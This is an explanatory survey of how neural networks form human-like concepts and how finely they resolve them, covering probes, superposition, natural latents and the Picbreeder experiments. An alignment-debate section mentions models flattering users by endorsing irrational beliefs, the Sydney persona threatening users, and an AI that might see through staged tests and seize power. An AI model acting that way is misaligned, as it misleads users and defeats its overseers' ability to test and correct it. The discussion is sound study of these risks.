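# Which human-like concepts neural networks learn, and how finely they resolve them

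## What a concept is inside a network, and what it means to resolve one finely

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers set the weights by running a training procedure, which compares the network's outputs with examples and corrects the weights until the errors are small. Researchers who examine a trained network often find patterns of internal activity that correspond to human distinctions nobody wrote into it. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, calls such concepts emergent because they are neither built in nor among the labels the network has to predict. For example, a network trained to sort photographs of places also developed units that respond to aeroplanes. These units help the network distinguish a hangar or an airfield from other scenes.

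Researchers disagree about whether a network's concepts are only as fine as "dog" or also include specific breeds, and if so, whether one can find and adjust the concept of a breed separately.

### From an input to a list of numbers

A network's neurons are arranged in layers. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, describes the basic design, in which each layer takes its input only from the layer before. A photograph enters as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The neurons' results form a new list, which the next layer processes in the same way. The last layer's list is the output, such as a score for each possible label.

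The list at each layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A list of n numbers is also a vector, which can be pictured as a point in n-dimensional space or an arrow from the origin to that point. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from this geometric picture. Language models take in text in pieces, roughly words, and each piece has its own vector at every layer. In Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model from Meta used in many of these experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

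Training starts from random weights. A loss function L turns the gap between the actual and the desired outputs into one number, and a step of gradient descent changes every weight w by the rule

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope, the rate at which the loss rises as this weight alone increases, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. For example, suppose a network has a single weight of 2, an input of 1, a desired output of 3 and squared error as its loss. The loss is (2 − 3)² = 1 and the slope is −2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 2.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. Large networks update billions of weights this way at once, using a small batch of examples each time.

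The training rule has no term for concepts, so it favours distinguishing golden retrievers from Labradors only to the extent that doing so lowers the loss or accompanies something else that does.

### Concepts as directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept is a direction in the space of representations, and that the representation of an input is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. Some neurons in image networks do correspond to a single concept, but according to the paper, such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

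The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman":

v(queen) − v(king) ≈ v(woman) − v(man)

One can compute a concept's direction similarly, by averaging the representations of inputs that have the property, averaging those that lack it, and subtracting. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) compare these directions across contexts, such as the direction from circle to square among red shapes and among blue ones. They measure the match by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In an image network they trained on pictures of simple objects, the score did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1, so a concept's direction can change somewhat with context.

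It is less clear how much of what a network represents has this form. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples refute the strong version. For instance, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, which needs a plane rather than a single direction. Many researchers now allow a concept to occupy a subspace, meaning a set of several directions taken together, such as this plane. No counterexample can refute the weak version, so Lee and colleagues want every claim of linear representation to name its model, layer, concept and test data.

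Their best illustration is a small network that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple classifiers) trained to tell black stones from white in its representations reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes trained to tell "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%. The network represented the board, but with a slightly different distinction from the one the researchers first tried.

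### More concepts than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, vectors of 4,096 numbers could hold only 4,096 concepts, which is few for a model that handles subjects as varied as dog breeds, French verbs and case law. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little, and called this superposition. They tested it on tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

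A smaller case from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows the price. Put three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let them stand for three unrelated concepts:

- dog: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- joking: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the representation by the concept's arrow, number by number, and adding the products. An input with only "dog" in it has the representation (1, 0), which gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three concepts. Setting the negative readings to zero makes the result exactly right. An input with both "dog" and "French" has the representation (0.5, 0.87), which gives each of them a reading of 0.5, half the correct value. When all three concepts are present, their arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same representation as a blank input.

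The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at a time. It also works much better in large spaces, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of storable features can still be exponential in the number of neurons when they must be read out by a simple linear method. A lack of room is therefore unlikely to keep a network from having fine concepts, but interference might. Overlapping directions cause little interference when their concepts appear at different times, but nested concepts appear together, since every golden retriever is also a dog.

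Work on these directions often uses three tools. One is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's representations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the representations carry information about the concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rewrites each representation as a sum of a few entries from it. Researchers call these entries latents and often interpret each one as a single concept.

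Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its representations while it runs. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text shifted towards the subject of the bridge.

### Grain

The grain of a concept is how fine a distinction it draws. The example from here on is a series of four concepts: animal, dog, retriever and golden retriever. Each covers fewer things than the one before and takes more detail to identify.

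Psychologists call the level that people find most natural in such chains the basic level. Park, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, used this idea to organize the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, into 20 basic classes, 127 subordinate ones and 505 fine ones. "Dog" is basic in their scheme. By the same logic, "retriever" would be subordinate and "golden retriever" fine, while "animal" is above the basic level.

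If concepts are directions, a fine concept should be a coarse one with something added. The vector for "dog" would be the vector for "animal" plus whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. Measurements fit this fairly well. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between a parent concept such as "mammal" and a child such as "dog", with the added part at right angles to the parent. By Pythagoras, the added part would then be nearly as long as the parent vector. The right angles call for some caution because, as Lee and colleagues point out, random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular.

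Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the pattern to word statistics. They assume that words close together in a tree of categories appear near each other in text more often, and prove from this that the directions along which word vectors vary most separate the broad categories first. In their example, plants separate from animals, then birds from fish and flowers from trees, and only later daisies from poppies. They confirmed this order in simple word vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In the simple word vectors, each added dimension captures a finer split, so a representation with too few dimensions loses the finest distinctions first.

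### Readable, used, separable

Saying that a network "has" the concept of a golden retriever can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another. Three tests distinguish these meanings.

A distinction is readable if a decoder can recover it from the representations. The result depends on the decoder as well as the network, so a failed linear probe does not prove that the distinction is absent. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which two rarely active features share one dimension. The best linear readout never explains more than half of the variation in either feature, but a simple non-linear one recovers both almost perfectly.

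A network uses a distinction if changing it in the representation changes the output in the corresponding way. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates use with readability, although a probe alone cannot establish use. Philosophers have long applied a similar requirement to minds. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) draws on accounts in which an inner state represents something because of both what causes it and what it causes.

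A distinction is separable if one can change it and leave others as they were. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test this by transplanting part of a representation. They give a language model a prompt about which continent Paris is in, and overwrite a chosen subspace with the values it takes for Tokyo. The answer should switch from Europe to Asia. They then make the same transplant while the model completes a sentence about what language people in Paris speak, and the answer should remain French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. A perfect score may be impossible, since some attributes may be inseparable inside the model. With nested concepts, the test works only for changes to the narrower concept, because a golden retriever can become a Labrador and stay a dog, but a dog cannot become a cat and stay a golden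 retriever.

The tests can give very different results, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a network only answers whether a photograph shows a dog. Researchers train a probe on its fifth layer to tell golden retrievers from Labradors, and the probe is right 94% of the time, so the distinction is readable. They then take the representation of a golden retriever, set its value along the probe's direction to what a Labrador would give, and let the network finish. For every photograph they try, the network still answers "dog" with the same confidence, so it does not use the distinction. The edit also flips a probe for "long coat" every time. The fifth layer carries information about coats, which came from the pixels, and the first probe had been inferring the breed from the coat. It therefore classifies a freshly clipped golden retriever as a Labrador. The layer does not represent breed separately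 from coat, so no edit can change one without the other.

Engels and colleagues noticed that a late hour shifts the representation of a weekday around the circle of weekdays towards the next day, as if the circle also encoded the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured this shift in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. When they pushed the representation along the circle towards the next day, the departure time that the model predicted for a train barely changed. A push of the same size along the part of the late-early difference that lies off the circle changed the prediction by an hour or two, which suggests that the model uses the time of day but represents it mostly outside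 the circle.

### What "human-like" can mean

In the loosest sense, a concept is human-like if people have a word for it. Even this definition excludes some of what networks may learn. For example, Elhage and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has described.

In a stricter sense, a network has a concept only if its boundary falls where people draw theirs. The boundaries can differ even when a human word seems to fit what the network has learned. Räz remarks that where people see a plane, a network may have picked up a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions fit the same objects in most airport photographs, but a fuel tanker might fit only the second. It is easy to mistake one concept for the other because researchers usually define a concept with a set of examples, and a small set is compatible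 with many boundaries. People's own boundaries also vary. Languages divide the range of colours into different numbers of terms, so a network that groups green and blue together matches the speakers of some languages but not others.

The third sense is about how typical people consider each member of a category. Most people would call a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. A network could agree with people about which animals are birds and still treat the penguin as more typical.

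There are four competing views about how finely trained networks distinguish concepts, from broad ones like animal to specific ones like golden retriever. The first is that gradient descent forms fine-grained human concepts. The second is that it breaks concepts into tangled pieces. The third is that networks share the broad human categories but not the fine distinctions. The fourth is that the level of detail researchers find depends on the tool they use to measure it.

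## The view that gradient descent forms fine-grained human concepts

The first view is that ordinary training gives a network many of the concepts people use, including ones as fine-grained as "golden retriever" or "this person is joking because they are upset", and that developers can then build the network's behaviour on them. Much of the case for this view comes from a dispute about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The dispute is over how closely training a network resembles biological evolution.

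### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI will not reliably end up with the goals its developers trained it for. Their main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favours genes according to inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of them an organism passes on through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Yet it produced people who use condoms, because human desires led to offspring in the conditions where they evolved, and people kept those desires when the conditions changed.

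*Evolution*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, quotes an older example from Yudkowsky. A candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food available to early humans, so it appeals to modern humans more than the healthy food that human taste evolved to find. Yudkowsky describes the candy bar as a point that "wasn't in the training dataset".

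Yudkowsky has also argued that the human genome contains no representation of inclusive genetic fitness, an idea biologists worked out only in the twentieth century. Natural selection could not make people want fitness as such, because a newborn's brain has no concept of fitness to attach a desire to. It could only attach desires to simpler signals that went along with fitness, such as sweetness. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot directly target even the concepts people do learn. For example, they cannot wire fear directly to the concept of death, because where that concept forms in the brain depends on what the person learns.

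Supporters of the first view mostly accept this account of genomes, but they think networks are different. A language model trained on human text can define inclusive genetic fitness very well and list what people want from a dog, which no dog's genome encodes. If a network has learned the concept its developers have as their goal, the developers can try to tie its behaviour directly to that concept instead of to a stand-in like sweetness.

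### From natural selection to breeding

Supporters of this view begin by comparing training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders decide where their animals live and which of them reproduce, whereas nobody made these choices for early humans. AI developers have control similar to that of breeders, since they choose the text a model learns from, the tasks it practises and the behaviour that earns a reward.

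Dog breeding should therefore be judged by whether dogs behave well around people, since that is what breeders wanted, and most dogs do. Nobody bred dogs to maximise their genetic fitness in every possible environment, so it would be odd to call dogs a failure for not pursuing it. The breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly ones that breeders selected for aggression.

Critics reply that the dog is a cherry-picked example, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species and each case took a long time. Supporters answer that the chimpanzees and lions in more pessimistic comparisons are no better as examples, since nobody has bred those animals for good behaviour over many generations. Even the supporters do not treat dogs as proof that breeding can instil human values, because a superintelligent dog might be devoted to its owners and still replace humanity with better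 owners.

The next step concerns where improvements come from. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear by chance, and can then only accept or reject the whole animal. Gradient descent calculates for every weight which way to move it. The advantage is easy to estimate. If all the weights of a network change by a small step of total length r, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ r · |∇L| · cos θ

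where |∇L| is the steepness of the loss and θ is the angle between the step and the steepest way up. A gradient step goes straight down, so cos θ is −1. For a random step in a space of N weights, cos θ is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a typical size of 1/√N. With a billion weights that is about 1/32,000. A random mutation would therefore make the network worse half the time, and when it helped, it would typically help about 32,000 times less than a gradient step of the same length.

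However, this argument is about speed, and a faster process does not necessarily produce finer concepts. Under some simplifying assumptions, the average result of many tiny mutations followed by selection is a step along the gradient, so selection would reach the same result given enough time. Some participants in the debate doubt that we can learn much about real evolution from those assumptions. Others object to calling gradient descent a form of selection, because it has no population of candidates to choose from.

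### Why the feedback should produce fine concepts

Starlight, a LessWrong contributor, argues that gradient descent should also produce finer-grained adaptations than evolution. A mutation spreads according to its effect over an animal's whole lifetime, so one that helps only in a single rare situation gains almost no advantage. Evolution therefore tends to produce coarse adaptations that are useful in many situations. Gradient descent calculates its corrections from individual examples, so it can adapt a network to the details of each.

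A made-up case shows how this could lead to the concept of a breed. Suppose a language model is reading an article about a golden retriever, and the next word is "feathering", the term for the long hair on the backs of its legs. A model that represents only "dog" might give this word a probability of 0.1%, and one that represents the breed might give it 1%. The usual loss for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct word, so the finer concept reduces the loss on this word from 6.9 to 4.6. If such a word comes up once in a million words, the average loss falls by only about 0.000002. But a training set of a trillion words would contain a million such words, and many of them would push the weights in a similar direction.

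The same reasoning applies to concepts about people. Starlight notes that a writer's joy affects which words come next, so detecting it helps a model predict those words. Supporters therefore expect training on text to produce concepts of many moods, motives and kinds of speaker, although nobody labels the text with them.

The argument has some gaps, since a simpler cue may predict the word almost as well as the concept does. In the example, a model could learn that "feathering" tends to follow "golden" and "coat" without having any general concept of the breed. Starlight calls the theory unpolished, but also thinks it might explain why networks seem to learn fragmented collections of shortcuts. The best correction for one example can miss a more general solution that would help only across many examples. Per-example feedback may therefore favour fine distinctions without favouring a single,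 reusable concept for each.

### Pope's case against the evolution analogy

Pope (2023) rejects the comparison with evolution for a different reason in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly jump and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect it often point to humans, whose abilities grew dramatically in a very short evolutionary time.

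Pope explains the human case by how learning within a lifetime relates to genetic evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the population's genes carries over. Humans got around this by passing some knowledge directly to the next generation through culture. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

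AI developers do not train models this way. Pope argues that to reproduce the human case, they would have to build a learning process inside another one, leave human values out of the inner one's objective, give it billions of times more computation than the outer one, and let it run unsupervised. Ordinary training uses most of its computation to adjust one large model directly. Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about AI if we know what caused the human leap and that cause is absent from AI development. Pope also holds that the human failure to pursue genetic fitness is no evidence about AI values.

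Newer models pose one challenge to this view, because developers train them to reason at length before answering, and this reasoning looks a little like an inner process that produces much of the answer. Unlike an animal's learning, it leaves the weights unchanged unless the developers train on the results.

Pope's argument is mainly about sudden gains in ability, but it also applies to concepts. People acquire the concept of a golden retriever by learning, so learning in the brain is a closer comparison for gradient descent than evolution is. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* agrees and adds that even a little knowledge of how networks train is a better guide than the evolution analogy.

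The comparison with human learning also changes the candy bar example. Someone who craves candy bars has usually eaten some, so they were part of the experience that formed the craving. But evolution fixed the basic rewards that shape a person's learning, and some of them reinforce cruelty or cheating. Developers, like breeders, can choose what they reward. Supporters therefore compare the fine adjustments of gradient descent to human learning, and the developers' control over the reward to breeding.

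### Natural abstractions

The argument so far gives a reason to expect fine-grained concepts, but no reason to expect them to match human ones. A network might divide the world just as finely in ways no person would recognise. One possible answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed. The hypothesis is that the world favours certain summaries, that a wide range of learners will find them, and that they include most everyday human concepts.

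Wentworth and David Lorell gave this a mathematical form, the natural latent. (The word has a different meaning here from a latent in a sparse autoencoder.) Take two separate bodies of data, X₁ and X₂, and a summary Λ. The summary is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is that it accounts for everything the two have in common, so that once Λ is known, neither tells us anything more about the other:

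P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is that either body of data is enough to work out the summary:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be records of thousands of golden retrievers from two unrelated sets of kennels, and let Λ be the breed's typical traits, such as build, coat and temperament, along with how much they vary. We can estimate these traits closely from either set of records. Once we know them, we learn almost nothing more about the dogs in one set from the records of the other. The typical traits are therefore very nearly a natural latent. The name of the oldest dog in the first set is not one, because we cannot learn it from the second set.

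Different learners should agree on such summaries. Suppose two learners, Ann and Ben, make the same predictions about the data, and Ann's summary meets the first condition exactly while Ben's meets the second exactly. Given Ann's summary, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ alone is independent of anything calculated from X₂ alone. Ben's summary can be calculated from either one alone, so given Ann's summary, it is independent of itself. This is possible only if Ann's summary determines Ben's. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the two learners have the same concept up to a change of notation. Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions for cases where the conditions hold only approximately.

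The result suggests which fine-grained concepts a network should share with people. Dog breeds are good candidates, because dogs of the same breed share many traits, which show up in any large sample of them. "Dogs whose owners are left-handed" is an equally fine category, but those dogs don't share a set of traits in this way. The boundary between green and blue is a harder case, because the spectrum is continuous there.

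Moral concepts matter most to the alignment debate, but it is unclear whether this view applies to them. People disagree about what kindness requires, so different samples of human judgements may not yield the same summary of it. A model could still learn how people disagree, including who tends to hold which opinion. That would help it predict text, but developers would still have to decide which version of the concept they want.

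The theorem also might not apply to trained networks. Its proof assumes that the learners already make the same predictions and have summaries of the right kind, but it does not show that gradient descent will produce such learners. A network that predicts well using many small shortcuts might not contain such a summary.

### Having a concept and acting on it

The most common objection is that a model can understand what its developers want without pursuing it. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, can continue a story in the voice of a kind character or a cruel one. It could memorise Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave, and still imitate Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some users in 2023.

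Supporters concede this but answer that post-training, a later stage in which developers reward some kinds of response over others, can make the connection. Many current models can recognise that a distressed user is expressing an irrational belief, and they often respond by gently questioning it. Supporters take this as evidence that training has tied a behaviour to a fairly fine concept. Models sometimes endorse the belief instead, which supporters blame on the training objective, since developers also train models to be pleasant to talk to.

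That explanation is plausible, but it reveals a difficulty for the view. In most conversations, the response that helps the user also pleases the user. A network with only coarse concepts might not distinguish helping from pleasing. A network with fine-grained concepts has both, and rewarding good responses may strengthen either one if the training examples rarely separate them. More generally, a network with finer concepts has the intended concept, but also many similar ones that fit the examples almost as well.

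The philosopher William MacAskill, criticising Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy between evolution and AI training, lists several advantages that developers have over evolution. They can test an AI in many environments, shape it in finer detail, look inside it and train it away from seeking power. Defenders of the analogy reply that the book uses it only to show that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated. They say the book's pessimism needs further premises, including that some of the complications are hard to spot, hard to fix, or appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. On this reading, MacAskill's points concern how well developers can find and fix problems, and defenders think the odd behaviour of current models shows that they do this poorly. Others find this reading too generous, since the book does not separate a single run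 of training from the whole process of development so carefully.

One participant argues that evolution is still a better comparison than breeding because humans went from a life with few options to one in which technology let them satisfy their desires in entirely new ways. A helpful chatbot might go through a similar change if it gained the ability to seize power. Bred dogs have never faced such a change, and developers cannot easily test how an AI would respond to it. The AI may see through a staged opportunity, and a series of small increases in power may not reveal how it would act with a great deal of it. Supporters of the breeding comparison suggest improving alignment and ability together, with frequent checks. This would help with problems that show up early, but not with behaviour that appears only once the AI has more power than any test could safely give it.

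### What the view predicts

The view's clearest prediction is that a simple probe should recover fine distinctions wherever they help to predict the training data. Larger models trained on more data should have more of these distinctions. If natural abstractions exist, networks of different designs should also make similar distinctions. It would count against the view if large models clearly separated dogs from cats but not one breed from another, or if probes for a breed depended on a proxy such as coat length.

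The view also predicts that networks use many of these distinctions, because a concept that formed because it improved the output should affect the output. Replacing the concept "golden retriever" with "Labrador" inside a model should change what it then writes about the dog's coat. Supporters cite sparse autoencoders, which often find latents with a recognisable meaning, and work at Anthropic that traced chains of such concepts through a model as it produced an answer.

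The arguments give the least support to separability. The theorem about natural latents shows that two learners' summaries carry the same information, but not how each learner stores it. One network could store a concept along a single direction while another spreads it over hundreds of places that other concepts also occupy. A gradient step also changes all the weights at once, including those that unrelated behaviour depends on. Yet supporters' hopes about alignment depend on some separability. Teaching a model to question delusions is much less useful if the model also starts to question beliefs that are unusual but sound. Supporters acknowledge that training on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behaviour much more widely, and that people's characters do not usually change this way after a few rewards.

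## The view that gradient descent breaks concepts into tangled pieces

Two networks can produce the same outputs but store what they have learned in very different ways. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that networks trained in the ordinary way tend to store it badly. They call the opposite view, that good representations develop by themselves as models get more data and computing power, representational optimism.

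Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if a single concept exists in several disconnected pieces, each of which the network uses in a different context. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated portrait also changes the leaves in the background. A representation with both faults is a fractured entangled representation. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which stores each concept once, reuses it wherever it applies and keeps it separate from unrelated concepts. They compare the first to a program with the same calculation pasted into many files, and the second to a program that defines the calculation in one place.

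Suppose a language model has learned separately about golden retrievers in veterinary articles, puppy advertisements and children's stories. It may write correctly about the breed in all three settings, and a probe trained on all three may recognise the breed every time. But if developers use veterinary articles to correct a mistake about the breed's diet, the model may still make the mistake in advertisements, and the correction may also change what it writes about Labradors. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this problem in causal terms: two representations can agree on all the observed data and disagree once someone intervenes on them.

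### Picbreeder

The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The software made random changes to the parents, combining them if there were several, and showed the visitor the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could breed from it. The site set no goal, so someone whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could start breeding teapots. Picbreeder ran from 2008 to about 2016, and the surviving data contain 9,758 published pictures with their ancestors (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*).

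Each picture is the output of a small neural network that runs once for every pixel. The network's inputs are the pixel's horizontal coordinate x, vertical coordinate y and distance from the centre, and its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

The neurons apply a mixture of functions. A sine function, for instance, produces repeating stripes. The bell curve 2e^(−x²) − 1 is symmetrical about x = 0 (it equals 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5), so a neuron that applies it to x responds equally on the left and the right. A later neuron that takes its input only from this one will be symmetrical too. Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, started with very small networks and occasionally added a neuron or a connection, so new features often built on old ones.

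These networks are unusually easy to inspect. Their only inputs are positions, so a researcher can record one hidden neuron's activity at every position and display it as a picture. The picture shows how the neuron responds to every input the network can receive, which nobody could show for a language model. Similarly, each pixel of the finished image shows the output for one input, so the whole image shows the network's output for every possible input, unlike a single image from a modern image generator.

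### The skull experiment

Kumar and colleagues chose a network that draws a skull. Some of its connections skipped several layers, so they first rebuilt it as a standard layered network, adding neurons that pass values unchanged through the skipped layers. The rebuilt network does the same calculation as the original.

They then trained a second network, with the same layers and neurons but random initial weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The target image was 256 × 256 pixels. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each using every pixel to reduce the mean squared error in colour. The resulting skull looked identical to the original.

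The hidden neurons of the two networks look very different. The bred network has only 24 distinct internal patterns, and its other neurons just carry these forward. Left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull and to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has far more patterns, many of them irregular patches of fine detail that look nothing like a skull. Its symmetry appears only in the output layer, after 12 layers without it.

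The researchers also swept single weights, changing one gradually while holding the rest fixed, to see how the picture changed. In the bred network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps distorted the skull in ways that had no clear meaning and usually destroyed its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose the sweeps in their figures to show both networks at their best, but also released the complete set.

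The same contrast appeared with a butterfly and an apple. In the bred apple network, one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained version, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem, and another changes the colour of both the stem and the background. Standard networks, whose only activation function sets negative sums to zero, were also disorderly inside, so the disorder did not come from the unusual mixture of functions.

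### Why breeding gave cleaner concepts

In this experiment, artificial selection produced cleaner concepts than gradient descent did. This poses a problem for the argument that gradient descent should give finer control than breeding because it calculates a correction for every weight. Picbreeder's visitors could only accept or reject random changes, and they judged the pictures, not the networks. Yet they ended up with a network in which one weight adjusts the mouth. Gradient descent matched the picture pixel by pixel, which can be done without using the same neurons to draw both halves of the skull.

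Kumar and colleagues think the order of events explains much of the difference. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th iterations, well before any of them resembled a skull. A face with eyes and a mouth came next, and the skull inherited both the symmetry and the face. The trained network was fitted directly to the finished picture and learned each side separately. Language models might have a similar problem, because they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. If a model needs arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly, it may develop a makeshift version that works only in calculus.

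Another explanation is that breeding rewards good organisation indirectly. In *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) studied canalization in Picbreeder genomes, where mutations have little effect on some traits while others remain free to vary. In the case they examined, canalization came from a modular and hierarchical structure that increased reproductive success. If most of a picture's offspring still look like faces but with different mouths, a visitor has several good ones to choose from, whereas a line soon ends if most of the offspring are smudges. Ordinary training has no equivalent, because the loss measures only the picture the network draws now, not those it would draw with slightly different weights.

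### Free choice or a fixed target

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target does more to fracture concepts than gradient descent does, and they do not claim that gradient descent always fractures them. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards particular Picbreeder images, without people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the networks people had bred for the same images. This suggests that evolution also produces messy networks when it has a fixed target, although a larger network is not necessarily a fractured one.

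Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models, which take in both images and text, and let them choose pictures without a goal. Most of the experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations. The models tended to publish many small variations of one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. On a measure of visual variety, the default setup scored 0.614, barely above the 0.612 for random choices, while the people's pictures scored 0.681.

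People reached a picture of a car through a face, an eye and a frog. The models reached one through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, subjects that are mostly much closer to each other. Giving the models up to 1,000 different personalities raised the visual score to 0.665 and the variety of subjects to slightly above the human level, but 10 to 20% of the pictures were then noisy patterns.

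Removing the target was therefore not enough to reproduce what people had done. However, Earle and colleagues compared only the pictures and their ancestry, not the hidden neurons. If the networks bred by models were as tidy as those bred by people, free choice would be the likelier cause of the tidiness. If not, something about human taste may matter, such as a liking for symmetry.

### Whether the tidy concepts are merely hidden

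The most technical objection is that Kumar and colleagues looked at the wrong thing. If concepts are directions, they need not line up with individual neurons, so a layer can contain a clean concept that no single neuron shows. Suppose s is a symmetrical pattern and a is a pattern whose right half is the negative of its left half. Two neurons with the activities

A = s + a and B = s − a

both look lopsided, but their average is exactly s. Someone who looks only at the neurons would conclude that the layer has no symmetry.

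To check this, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most, and pictured the activity along those directions instead of the neurons. The trained skull network looked slightly more orderly, but nothing like the bred one. When they also changed whole columns of weights in random directions, the bred network still produced recognisable skulls with the symmetry intact, while the trained network still produced distortions.

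These checks make the objection less plausible but don't rule it out. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that principal components are only one of many possible sets of directions. A random direction is also unlikely to line up with any particular concept, so random sweeps could miss a clean direction for the mouth. The bred network succeeds in this test partly because any weighted sum of symmetrical patterns is itself symmetrical, so symmetry in its early layers usually survives changes to the later weights. The random sweeps are good evidence that the bred network has a shared basis for both sides of the skull, but weaker evidence that the trained network has no separate concept of a mouth.

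### Wiring and depth

Another problem is that the bred skull network has few connections, and converting it to a standard network adds the missing ones with weights of zero. The second network started with random weights on those connections, so it had many more ways to mix its neurons. Kumar and colleagues also tried gradient descent on the original irregular wiring, but all three attempts got stuck before they could draw the skull. The tidy concepts might therefore come from the sparse wiring that breeding produced, and not from anything else about selection.

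Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* by keeping the bred network's wiring pattern, randomising the other weights and retraining the network. With suitable settings, many of the hidden patterns were symmetrical, though the network never became as tidy as the original.

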